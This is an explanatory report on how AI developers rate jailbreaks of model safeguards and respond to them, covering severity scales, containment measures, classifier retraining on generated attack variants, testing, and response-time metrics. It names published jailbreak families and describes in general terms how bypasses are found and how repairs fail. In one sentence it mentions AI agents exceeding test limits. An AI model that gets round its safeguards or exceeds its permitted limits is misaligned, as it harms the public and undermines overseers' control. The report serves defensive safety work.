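| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same (0) | It produces expert-level results or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused (4) |
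| Breadth | How many different targets and tasks the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability (0) | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, which works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | It is public or very easy to find (full score) |

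Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A bypass scores higher on capability gain if it helps experienced attackers as well as beginners, and lower if attackers need expert knowledge to tell its good results from its bad ones. Participants in Anthropic's 2025 trial would have scored low on ease because, even after getting answers to seven of the eight questions, they needed at least three more hours of work for the last one.

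Staff add the four scores and convert the total into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Adding the scores makes sense if the axes are also logarithmic, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. A bypass that is ten times as useful and ten times as easy to obtain would then be about a hundred times as dangerous. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however broad or well known the technique is.

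*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A bypass that yields only a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is rated CJS-0 because many tutorials contain the same material.

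The calculated level is a floor, so reviewers can raise it but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to do so:

- One output is serious enough to need a response by itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.
- No quick repair exists because the bypass exploits a fundamental capability of the model.
- The bypass becomes much more dangerous when combined with another that is still open.

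A bypass is more urgent when it can't be repaired quickly, because people can use it for longer. In its 2025 plan, Anthropic expected that it could often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but that a new kind of defence would take weeks to months. A bypass that needs a new kind of defence should therefore get stronger containment until that defence is ready.

### Scoring Log4Shell at different dates

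Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how the severity of a bypass depends on what other tools can do at the time. Log4Shell, which became public in December 2021, is a critical flaw in Log4j, a component many Java programs use to record their activity. In the example, a bypass gets a model to find Log4Shell, either in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, or today.

To apply all four axes, suppose the technique finds only this flaw, it works with a single prompt, and the researcher who discovered it keeps it secret. The middle column adds a date between Anthropic's two.

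| | Before anyone else can find the flaw | Soon after it becomes public | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 4: an expert-level discovery with severe consequences | Low: attackers can read about the flaw, and the model only saves them some work | 0: every scanner detects it |
| Breadth | 0: a single vulnerability | 0 | Not scored |
| Ease of weaponization | High: one prompt | High | Not scored |
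| Discoverability | 0: kept secret | 0 | Not scored |
| Level | Reviewers would probably raise the calculated level because the flaw is new, critical and widespread | Lower, with less reason to raise it | CJS-0 |

The model does the same thing in all three columns, and the level falls only because other tools have become able to do it too. The level can also rise without any change in the model. If someone had published the prompt before the flaw was known, discoverability would have gone from zero to its maximum. Staff therefore need to rescore a bypass when its prompt leaks or a new tool appears.

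Similarly, users no longer needed a bypass to search for software vulnerabilities less than three months after the government suspended Fable 5, partly over this behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Fable 5.1, states that the model lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

The same system card, dated 1 September, refers readers to the July draft, so Anthropic was apparently still using that version. The card reports no evidence of a "critical severity" bypass for Fable 5.1. On the scale, this rules out only known CJS-4 bypasses, so testers could still have found one at CJS-3.

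### Who should assign the score

A developer scoring its own product has an interest in a low result. The floor stops reviewers from lowering the level after the calculation, but a developer can still get a low result by scoring capability gain as zero, which ends the calculation before it reaches the other axes. Capability gain is also the hardest score for outsiders to check, because they would need to run the technique and compare the results with those of other models.

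Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security newsletter article, compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining the scoring system for flaws in their own products. It suggests moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance and is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws. The article's writer acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project. Anthropic is also represented in it.

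CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported bypass, try variants of it on models from across the industry and judge its severity. They would have less reason than the developer to favour a low score, and they could make the comparisons needed to measure capability gain. But they might be slow if many reports arrived at once. As a practical compromise, the developer could assign a provisional score immediately, and an outside body could review the serious cases and a random sample of those scored as zero.

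Whoever does the scoring, a bypass that a trusted researcher keeps private scores zero for discoverability, even if other people could find it easily. This is a weakness because it lowers the priority of reports that researchers have handled responsibly, and a researcher whom the developer ignores could raise the score by publishing. It would be safer to score how hard the technique is to find and record separately whether it has leaked.

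#### What other scales measure

The four axes in the CNAS proposal are universality, depth, unlocks (how dangerous the resulting content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique). Depth, which has no direct equivalent in CJS, distinguishes bypasses that work for a single answer from those that keep working through a long conversation or agentic task.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* instead gives considerable weight to how many companies are affected. Its score out of 10 is

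10 × (0.25 × *BV* + 0.15 × *BM* + 0.3 × *RT* + 0.3 × *FD*)

where *BV* and *BM* are the shares of tested vendors and models on which the bypass works, *RT* reflects its flexibility across subjects and *FD* the danger of its outputs. A bypass with top marks for flexibility and danger scores 10 if it works on every model from five vendors. If it works on only one vendor's models, and these are a fifth of the total, it scores 6.8. This suits a clearinghouse deciding whom to warn, but a developer whose own model is the only one affected has no reason to respond more slowly.

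Software security shows the risk of judging urgency by severity alone. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and US federal agencies long used its scores to set repair deadlines. Resilient Cyber reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced this approach with one that gives more weight to circumstances, because CVSS does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. CJS also doesn't measure whether anyone is using a bypass. A developer can partly fill this gap by searching stored conversations for the technique as soon as a report arrives. The developer should also consider what the model can do in each product, since a bypass is more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot.

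#### Whether the scale suits biology

CJS would need substantial changes before developers could use it to rate bypasses of safeguards against biological weapons. It gives its highest scores for capability gain to bypasses that help experts, but the threshold behind Anthropic's 2025 safeguards concerns models that could significantly help people with only a basic scientific education obtain or use such weapons. A bypass that helped beginners but taught experts nothing would score low on CJS, even though the safeguards were mainly meant to prevent such help.

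The moving baseline is also harder to defend. Once scanners can detect a software flaw, defenders benefit along with attackers, so its severity can reasonably fall, but people are no safer when a second AI model can explain how to make a pathogen. If the baseline included rival models with weak safeguards, each developer could cite the others' failures as a reason to treat its own as minor. Anthropic's 2025 report avoided this problem by measuring harm against the tools attackers had in 2023.

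Breadth would also need a different definition. Anthropic expected someone developing a weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so breadth should measure how much of that process the bypass covers. However, the company acknowledged that a beginner might quickly get a useful plan and carry it out without further help. A biological scale should therefore allow a high score for a narrow bypass that unlocks an especially important step. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support extending shared scales to other catastrophic risks and suggest using existing standards such as BioTIER in biology.

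### The response promised for the most severe bypasses

Anthropic promised in June 2026 to begin deploying preliminary mitigations for the most severe class of bypass immediately "upon confirmation of severity". It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels 24 hours a day. Continuous monitoring should prevent a report sent on a Friday evening from waiting until Monday.

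The promise sets no limit on how long confirmation may take. If staff take four days to reproduce a bypass and agree on its level, Anthropic can keep its promise and still leave the bypass open in the meantime. It is also unclear which cases qualify. Anthropic's example in June was a bypass that attackers were already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, but its July example of CJS-4 was a publicly shared prompt, with no mention of an attack in progress. If the immediate response applied only once an attack had begun, it would come too late to prevent the first damage. A safer rule would be to start a measure that is easy to apply and reverse as soon as a report looks credible and potentially critical, and to lift it if the bypass turns out to be minor.

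## Containing the bypass and putting a tested replacement in place

Once staff have judged a bypass serious, containing it gives them time to build and test a proper repair, but each extra day of containment also burdens harmless users.

### Choosing a containment measure

| Measure | Cost to users | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary matching rule | Low, if the wording is distinctive | The bypass circulates as a fixed text |
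| Stronger checks on more traffic | Slower answers; the developer also pays for more computing | An available classifier detects the bypass but does not yet check every request |
| Account suspension | Loss of service for the suspended accounts only | Few people know the bypass, and records show who is using it |
| Wider safety margin | More refusals, mostly for people who work in the affected subject | The bypass is serious, and a lower threshold catches most uses of it |
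| Routing to a weaker model | Worse answers to some requests | The weaker model lacks the dangerous capability |
| Withdrawal of a feature | Loss of the feature for everyone | The bypass works only through that feature |
| Withdrawal of the model | Loss of the model for everyone | People are using a critical bypass, and nothing cheaper stops it |

The severity of the bypass should determine how strict the first measure is. If strangers are sharing a universal bypass for weapons questions, staff should start with a strict measure and relax it over the following hours or days, because they can't take back an answer once an attacker has it. For a narrow bypass reported privately by one trusted researcher, a matching rule may be enough.

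Anthropic's May 2025 list of possible responses included pattern-matching filters and larger classifiers that need more computing power. A larger classifier shifts much of the burden from users to the developer, because better detection can replace some extra refusals. But the developer needs to have the classifier ready and enough spare computing power to run it.

A wider safety margin affects some users much more than others. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5 into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses such as writing exploits, low-risk uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. It wants the classifier to block prohibited and high-risk uses and allow benign ones. Anthropic would also like to allow many low-risk requests, but the classifier blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. Widening that margin therefore affects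 security staff first and then ordinary programmers.

Cyber safeguards can hinder even people whose work has nothing to do with security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights but looser safeguards. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks that involved no cyberattack.

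Routing blocked requests to a weaker model makes a wide margin easier to tolerate, but it can mislead anyone measuring the main model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before its withdrawal in June 2026, because the system refused some of their prompts or passed them to Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. During a response, the developer's own staff could also mistake the weaker model's answers for the main model's unless they log which model answered each request. The weaker model also needs testing, because according to paddo, every attack that succeeded in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

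Staff in a hurry may be tempted to contain a bypass without telling users, because a hidden safeguard can be released sooner. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on AI research. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so the company could release it quickly with very few false positives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic reversed this policy one day after launch. The company called the policy "the wrong tradeoff".

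Developers can reasonably keep the details of a temporary rule secret, since publishing them would help attackers get around it. Concealing that a rule has affected someone's answer is much harder to justify. Even without the exact reason, a notice that a safeguard blocked the request would give honest users enough information to try another tool or report a mistake.

Withdrawing a model stops any bypass of it, but attackers may switch to other models. Anthropic says weaker models could find everything the Amazon researchers had obtained from Fable 5, so the withdrawal hindered attackers very little while leaving everyone else without the model for 19 days. Withdrawal is most justified when the bypass unlocks a dangerous capability that no other available model has.

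### Building a replacement from a few examples

At first, staff may have only one or two examples of a bypass, and a classifier trained on one prompt may learn to recognise little more than that prompt. To get more training examples, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had a language model write many variants of each one. The model first summarised the technique and then applied it to other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each kind of attack. Many of the results were poor imitations, but enough were good to train on.

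The researchers used the variants in five different defences.

| Defence | How it uses the examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned input classifier | Trains an existing classifier further on the attacks and an equal number of harmless prompts | Best on both familiar attacks and new variants |
| Matching rules | A model writes a pattern for each attack and revises it if it also matches harmless prompts | Strong on familiar attacks after one example, much weaker on new variants |
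| Embedding classifier | Converts each prompt into a list of numbers and fits a simple statistical model to separate attacks from harmless prompts | Also much weaker on new variants |
| Classifier with examples in its instructions | Shows the classifier the five known attacks most similar to each incoming prompt | Lost less of its effect on new variants than rules or embeddings did |
| Defensive reminder | Adds a short text to the user's prompt to steer the main model away from harm | Sometimes better on new variants, but gained little from more generated examples |

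The attacks came from six published families (PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher). For each family, the researchers also prepared an altered version that was not used to train the defences. The main models they tested the defences on were GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Llama 3 and Mistral. In each case, the open classifier Llama Guard 2 checked the input.

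A classifier fine-tuned on one example from each attack family cut the attack success rate more than 240-fold on familiar attacks and more than 15-fold on the altered versions. For example, a 240-fold cut would reduce a 48% success rate to 0.2%, and a 15-fold cut would reduce it to about 3%.

The variants accounted for much of this success. When the researchers trained the classifier on only the original examples, repeated to match the amount of data, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across familiar and altered versions. With 1,000 attempts to write variants per family, the rate fell to about 1.3%. Using a more capable model to write the variants helped less. Switching from the weakest model to the strongest, which had about 50 times as many parameters, cut successful attacks by roughly 40%, and the improvement was uneven. A team with little time should therefore probably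 generate more variants before looking for a better model.

#### What the benchmark leaves out

The "rapid" in the title refers to how few examples the method needs. Peng and colleagues did not time a full response, and they assumed the developer could recognise successful attacks by reviewing answers afterwards. A real developer also has to notice the bypass, confirm it and deploy the new classifier in every product.

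The researchers chose the altered attacks in advance, but a real attacker can keep trying prompts against the new classifier until one works. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how a developer generated its training examples might design new techniques to get around the method.

The study probably also understates how much the fine-tuned classifier would increase refusals of harmless requests. Peng and colleagues found only a minimal rise, but they measured it on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from which automated filters had removed inappropriate content. Those filters probably also removed many borderline requests, which a stricter classifier is most likely to get wrong. The harmless prompts used in training came from WildChat as well, so the classifier may have learned what harmless requests look like in that collection and could do worse on traffic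 from a hospital or a security company.

Even a perfect version of the method would suit only some kinds of misuse. The developer can repair the safeguard before most of the harm is done if an attacker needs weeks of help. But when a single answer could cause serious harm, a repair made after the first successful use may come too late, so the original safeguard has to be strong enough by itself.

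### What later work found

Peng and colleagues trained their classifier on all six families at once, but a developer learns of bypasses one at a time, and each round of training may weaken what the classifier learned before. Yang, Fu and colleagues (*AdaptiveGuard*, 2025) tested this with a small classifier that continues to learn after release. They first measured the performance of an unchanged classifier, Llama Guard. It blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts when disguised by each of three attacks.

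AdaptiveGuard looks for prompts unlike anything in its original training data. For each prompt *x*, it calculates the distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt:

*d*(*x*, *c*) = √[(*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)]

*c* is the class, safe or unsafe, and *f*(*x*) is the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the classifier. *μ* is the average of those lists for the class, and Σ describes how ordinary prompts vary, so that common kinds of variation add less to the distance. If the distances to both classes exceed a threshold, the system treats the prompt as a possible new attack and adjusts a small part of the classifier's weights.

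AdaptiveGuard reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two training updates, compared with four for Llama Guard. The slowest attack took 38 updates, so some techniques are much harder to learn than others. After all the updates, AdaptiveGuard scored 85% on the original kinds of prompt, using a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, while the larger Llama Guard scored 80%. AdaptiveGuard's score varied by only about 0.4% as it learned, which suggests that a classifier can learn new attacks without forgetting much.

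Fully automatic learning would still be risky in live service. The detector found 95.5% of the new attacks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were attacks. If half the test prompts were attacks, it wrongly flagged about 3% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if one request in 10,000 were an attack, it would flag about 330 harmless requests for each attack it found. A system that learned from these flags without checking them would gradually start blocking unusual but harmless requests. Attackers might even send such requests to make the service unusable.

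Staff who need a classifier before training has finished can make one by putting a few examples into the instructions of a general-purpose model. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI built input and output classifiers this way. These outperformed ShieldGemma, an open safeguard model, across three attacks and two sets of harmful requests, and cut the attack success rate to zero on the set about catastrophic misuse. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning worked better than adding examples to the instructions. The two results are compatible because McKenzie and colleagues compared their classifiers with a ready-made model that nobody had retrained for the attacks. An attack designed specifically for the new classifiers would have a better chance of success than those three did. The approach therefore looks useful for containment until a trained classifier is ready.

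### Anthropic's rapid response procedure

Anthropic has adopted training on generated variants. Its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which cover weapons-related requests, includes a test of how well and how quickly this works.

The company tested retraining using about 16,000 prompts that outside testers had written while attacking a previous system. It trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half of the prompts, which cut the success rate of the later half from 11% to 0.53%.

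Splitting the prompts by date is more realistic than splitting them at random, because a developer has to defend against future prompts using past ones. But the later prompts came from the same exercise, so many probably continued techniques that testers had already tried. The testers were also attacking the old classifier and had no chance to adapt to the new one. The test is therefore good evidence that retraining stops people from continuing to use a known technique, but weaker evidence that it stops them from finding a new one.

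Anthropic reports that building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it with automated tests took one to two hours. Deployment could add days in some cases, and the company expected such repairs to take 1 to 10 days. A developer that wants to shorten a response of several days will probably gain more from faster confirmation, review and deployment than from faster training.

The repair also increased false positives. The classifier wrongly blocked 21.5% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, up from 17.9%. These questions are much closer to the forbidden subject than ordinary traffic, so the increase for most users would be far smaller, but a biologist might notice that one more question in every 28 is blocked. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce the problem by generating more harmless examples of advanced biology for the training data, which would take more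 time.

### Tests before release

A replacement should first block the reported technique, which is the easiest test to pass because the developer trained the classifier for it. The Fable 5 classifier blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. To support a rate above 99% with 95% confidence, testers need about 300 attempts with no failures, and more if any get through. They should also read the answers that get through, because a useless answer matters less than a complete one. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases, Fable 5 might provide information too general to help an attacker.

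The replacement then has to block variants of the bypass that were not in its training data. Staff should set some variants aside for testing before training begins, and get others from a different model or from people who didn't help build the classifier. Otherwise, the training and test prompts may be phrased so similarly that the repair looks better than it is. A few hours of attacks on the finished classifier by skilled people would reveal more than another thousand generated prompts, because people can learn from each failed attempt.

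#### Older bypasses

A developer should keep every confirmed bypass and test each new version against all of them. Anthropic did something similar before releasing its 2025 safeguards. It took attacks from an earlier bug bounty that had obtained at least half the detail an undefended model would give. Its previous system blocked 93.1% of these attacks, and the new one blocked 98.3%. The company also created about 10,000 prompts by applying known bypass techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, and the new system blocked 99.7% of the prompts.

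A new system can miss fewer attacks overall and still let through some that the old one blocked. At these rates, the old system would miss 69 of 1,000 prompts and the new one would miss 17, but all 17 could be prompts that the old system had blocked. Staff should therefore compare the two versions prompt by prompt and investigate every attack that only the new version lets through.

#### Ordinary traffic

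Testers also need harmless requests, sorted by subject, because an overall average can hide a high rate of wrongly blocked requests in a small profession. The categories that Anthropic published for cybersecurity would be a good basis for this test. A new classifier should block nearly all prohibited and high-risk requests and allow nearly all benign ones. The developer has to decide in advance how many low-risk requests it is willing to block.

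By that standard, Fable 5's repair had a clear drawback, because the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic's own list counts as benign. Although the company announced this on 30 June 2026 and said it would notify users of each block, many people thought the model itself had become worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm needed a day to show that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. A developer that releases a strict repair should expect such complaints and publish its own measurements of the repair's effect.

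Tests of harmful requests need similar care, because a perfect block rate is not always the goal. In 2025, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of prompts or answers in one public test of hazardous knowledge and 72.3% in a test of virology, but 100% in the company's own test of attack planning. The public tests deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions, so a classifier that blocked everything in them would probably also block a lot of legitimate science.

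#### The outside check

For Fable 5, researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and the new safeguards. Testing both lets outsiders tell whether a repair has weakened anything that used to work. Anthropic's account is the only source for their favourable verdict, and it gives none of their measurements. Anthropic has since promised to share new safeguards with the government for independent testing whenever it responds to a significant bypass.

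The results of an outside check depend on the attacks used. According to The Hacker News (2026), an external partner tried 30 public bypass techniques on Fable 5 before release, and the model complied with none of its harmful single requests about cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute developed its own technique and bypassed the same model's safeguards within hours. A developer can rerun public techniques in minutes to confirm that old bypasses no longer work, but only new attacks can show how the replacement will hold up next month, and testers need time to invent them. If the bypass is urgent, the developer could release the new classifier after the quick check and continue the longer one afterward.

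### A release decision with invented numbers

Suppose a model receives 100 million harmless requests a day. Staff have contained a universal bypass by lowering the old classifier's threshold, and they have trained two candidate replacements. Before testing, they agreed that a replacement must block at least 98% of attempts with the reported technique, 90% of unseen variants and 99% of older bypasses. It must also flag no more than 0.25% of harmless requests.

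| | Old classifier | Lowered threshold | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported technique blocked | 10% | 85% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Unseen variants blocked | 10% | 70% | 74% | 95% |
| Older bypasses blocked | 99.0% | 99.2% | 96.5% | 99.1% |
| False positive rate | 0.05% | 0.60% | 0.15% | 0.20% |
| Harmless requests blocked per day | 50,000 | 600,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 |

Candidate B meets all four limits. Candidate A blocks 99.6% of attempts with the reported technique and blocks fewer harmless requests than candidate B, but it misses a quarter of the variants and more than three times as many older bypasses as the old classifier did.

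Candidate B's false positive rate is 0.15 percentage points higher than the old classifier's, which means 150,000 more harmless requests blocked each day, or 4.5 million in 30 days. If attackers try the reported technique 1,000 times a day, the old classifier lets 900 attempts through and candidate B lets 12 through. At that rate, candidate B blocks about 170 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stops. Most people would accept this for a bypass that helps with biological weapons, but it would be hard to justify for one that reveals only what other models already provide.

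The extra blocks may also be concentrated in one kind of work. Suppose that 20 million of the requests are about coding and receive 80% of the extra blocks. The false positive rate for coding requests then rises by 0.6 percentage points. If the blocks were independent, an AI agent that makes 200 requests during a programming task would have about a 70% chance of at least one additional interruption. Automatic routing to a weaker model would let many of these tasks continue.

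The staff could spend three more days improving candidate B until its false positive rate fell to 0.15%. In the meantime, they would have to keep the lowered threshold, which blocks 400,000 more harmless requests a day than candidate B does. The delay would block an extra 1.2 million harmless requests. The improved version would block 50,000 fewer a day than candidate B, so it would take 24 days to make up the difference. The lowered threshold would also let through about 150 attempts a day with the reported technique, compared with 12 for candidate B. The staff should release candidate B now and use the improved version when it is ready.

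If a matching rule blocked the technique just as well but affected almost no harmless users, three more days of work would be easy to justify.

### How repairs fail

A repair that fits the reported wording too closely works in the developer's tests and fails within days. Candidate A shows the typical warning sign, a large gap between its results on the reported technique and on variants. Matching rules are especially prone to this, as Peng and colleagues found, but a trained classifier can have the same problem. If all the attack examples are in one language or file format, the classifier may learn to block that language or format. It would then miss the same technique in another language and block harmless requests in the first. Staff can reduce both errors by varying the language and format of the generated attacks and including the same languages and formats in the harmless training examples.

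Retraining can also make the classifier vulnerable to older bypasses again, particularly if the new training data contains only the latest one. Yang and colleagues limited this by changing only a small part of the classifier's weights, and a developer can also include older bypasses in every round of training. If a replacement is urgent but does worse on older attacks, staff could run it alongside the old classifier and block whatever either one flags. This preserves the old protection but requires more computing and produces more false positives. Combining candidate A with the old classifier would give a false positive rate of at most 0.20%, about the same as candidate B's, but would still miss too many of the new variants.

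A mistake during installation can stop a classifier from running while the main model continues to answer, so nobody needs a bypass. Anthropic says it would regard such a period as somewhat like one in which a universal bypass was available, but worse. Staff should therefore set up the system to return an error when a classifier is missing, and test this before they begin the replacement.

The opposite failure is containment that stays in place indefinitely. Developers hear about bypasses but often don't hear about mistaken refusals, because most harmless users who are refused rephrase the question or go elsewhere. The staff who added a temporary rule may have moved on to the next bypass, and nobody else wants to be responsible for removing it. After a few years, the service could have hundreds of these rules, each blocking a few harmless requests for reasons nobody remembers.

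Fable 5's wide margins began as launch precautions, but they show how slowly a developer may relax a strict safeguard. Anthropic argues that its very broad biology classifier let it release the model weeks or months earlier. In August 2026 it narrowed the classifier for health and educational questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for their research. Similarly, Anthropic wrote in September that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. It kept the margin wide because the new model was better at cyberattacks. That reason is legitimate, but it could apply to every future model.

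To keep temporary measures from becoming permanent, staff should give each one an owner, a review date and a condition for removal when they introduce it. A measure should not expire automatically on its review date, because the replacement might be late. Once the replacement is in service, staff can set a temporary blocking rule to record what it would have blocked without blocking it. If two weeks of records contain only harmless requests that the new classifier rightly allowed, they can delete the rule. If the records contain attacks, staff should add them to the next round of training and turn blocking back on until that round is finished.

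## Measuring response time and deciding what is fast enough

A developer that replaces a safeguard in three days may do worse than one that takes ten if the faster replacement misses reworded versions of the bypass or blocks far more harmless requests. Judging a response therefore requires measuring the quality of the repair as well as its speed. Six measures cover most of what matters.

| Measure | Formula | Who can observe it | How a developer could flatter the figure |
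|---|---|---|---|
| Time to confirm | Confirmation − report | The developer; the reporter, if the developer replies | Start the clock when someone opens the report |
| Time to contain | Containment − report | The developer; anyone who keeps retrying the bypass | Block only the exact wording, or only the reporter's account |
| Time to replace | Replacement in every affected product − report | Mostly the developer | Count containment as the repair, or stop the clock at the first product |
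| Remaining attack success | Variants that still work ÷ variants that worked before the repair | The developer and outside testers | Train the classifier on the test variants |
| Added false positives | Rate after the repair − rate before the bypass | The developer, on live traffic; outsiders, on a fixed set of harmless prompts | Compare with the containment period, or leave out requests sent to a weaker model |
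| Share of bypasses that return | Closed bypasses that work again ÷ closed bypasses retested | The developer; testers, for their own bypasses | Retest only once, or count a reworded return as a new bypass |

No single measure is enough, because a developer can improve any one of them while making others worse. Blocking every question about chemistry would contain a chemical weapons bypass within minutes, but the false positive rate would be very high.

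### Getting the figures right

All three times start at the report, and a later start can make a response look much faster. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published a containment time after AI agents it was testing had gone beyond the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs. Staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. That is fast, but it excludes the time the agents had been active before the alert.

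Outsiders can measure containment with a script that retries the bypass every few minutes and records when the bypass stops working, much as Willison's script recorded when he lost access to Claude Fable 5. The script should use several accounts with no link to whoever reported the bypass, because a ban on one account could otherwise look like containment. Outsiders can't see when a developer confirms a bypass, so that date should come from a log that an auditor can inspect.

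Remaining attack success depends heavily on which variants the tester tries. Suppose a tester writes 80 variants, of which 50 worked before the repair and 5 still work after it. The remaining success is 5 out of 50, or 10%. Dividing by all 80 would give 6%, because the 30 variants that never worked would count as successes for the repair. Even at 10%, a persistent attacker would have an 88% chance of getting through at least once in 20 independent tries. OpenAI accounts for persistence in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra by passing the model only if it withstands every one of a given number of attacks.

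The source of the test prompts matters just as much. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 97.3% of bypass prompts about high-risk biology, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused only 5.8%. OpenAI explains that attacker models had created the prompts to defeat earlier models, so the older model's score is a poor measure of how it performs in ordinary use. To check that Astra had not just learned patterns in the prompts of the attackers it was trained against, OpenAI took half the test prompts from an attacker that had not contributed to the training data.

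OpenAI checked whether old bypasses worked again on Astra and found "no material regressions". Neither previously reported cyber bypasses nor systematic variations of known attacks produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a test of attack-writing ability. This is encouraging, but readers can't tell how strong the evidence is without knowing how many bypasses were retested. If 20 old bypasses all fail, the true share that would work again could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

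The fairest summary of a developer's speed across many bypasses is the share it closed within a fixed number of days. Every bypass left unrepaired counts as a failure, so the slowest cases still affect the result.

### What each day of delay allows

The cost of delay depends on how fast a bypass spreads. As an illustration, suppose that successful uses start at 10 a day and double daily. The total before containment after *T* days is

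*N*(*T*) = 10 × (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2

If containment takes one day, there are about 14 successful uses, and if it takes five days, there are about 447. The five-day total is higher than the sum of 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160, which is 310, because it includes growth within each day. A sixth day would add another 462, more than the first five days combined.

If the bypass stays with a small group that uses it 10 times a day, the group will use it 50 times in five days. Replacing the safeguard on day five instead of day one therefore allows 40 more uses in this case and about 430 more in the other case. Staff should respond fastest when a bypass is already public or likely to leak.

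Partial containment also gains less time than it seems to. If a stricter threshold stops 85% of attempts after one day, successful uses fall from 20 a day to 3. If attempts keep doubling daily, successful uses return to 20 a day in less than three days. Attempts can't double forever, because the number of interested users is limited, but staff have to make most of their decisions in the first week.

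### How often the system is open

Developers close one bypass and then face another, so it is also useful to estimate how much of the time some bypass is available. If a new one appears on average *F* days after the last was closed, and each stays open for *R* days, then

share of time open = *R* / (*F* + *R*)

In a second example, *F* is 30 days. A two-day repair leaves the system open 2/32 of the time, which is about 6%, or 23 days a year. A ten-day repair leaves it open 10/40 of the time, which is 25%, or 91 days a year.

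*R* has to include the time before the developer learns of the bypass. A developer that repairs bypasses in two days but takes eight days to hear about them also leaves its system open 25% of the time. It could reduce its exposure much more by improving its monitoring and reporting channels than by training classifiers faster.

The formula assumes that nobody finds another bypass while one is open. If people keep finding them independently, at an average of one every 30 days, the shares become 6% and 28%. The formula is therefore good enough for short repairs but too optimistic for long ones.

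The share of time that a bypass is open depends only on the ratio of *R* to *F*, so making bypasses five times harder to find reduces it exactly as much as repairing them five times faster. A developer can choose the cheaper improvement, although a stronger safeguard also prevents some first uses.

### How the harm sets the target

How fast a response has to be depends on how long an attacker needs access before causing serious harm, not on either calculation. Peng and colleagues point out that rapid response works best when real damage requires sustained use of the bypassed model.

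Suppose someone with little training needs ten days of unrestricted help, spread over a longer project, to make a biological weapon. If each bypass works for ten days, one is enough. If each works for two days and the next appears 30 days after the last is closed, the same person needs five bypasses and about 130 days, even if they obtain each one as soon as it appears. They also risk being noticed with each bypass. Repairing bypasses within days would therefore stop many such projects and greatly delay the rest.

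By contrast, an expert who has solved every problem but one might need only a few minutes with the model. Even a fast response would then only limit how many other people get the same answer.

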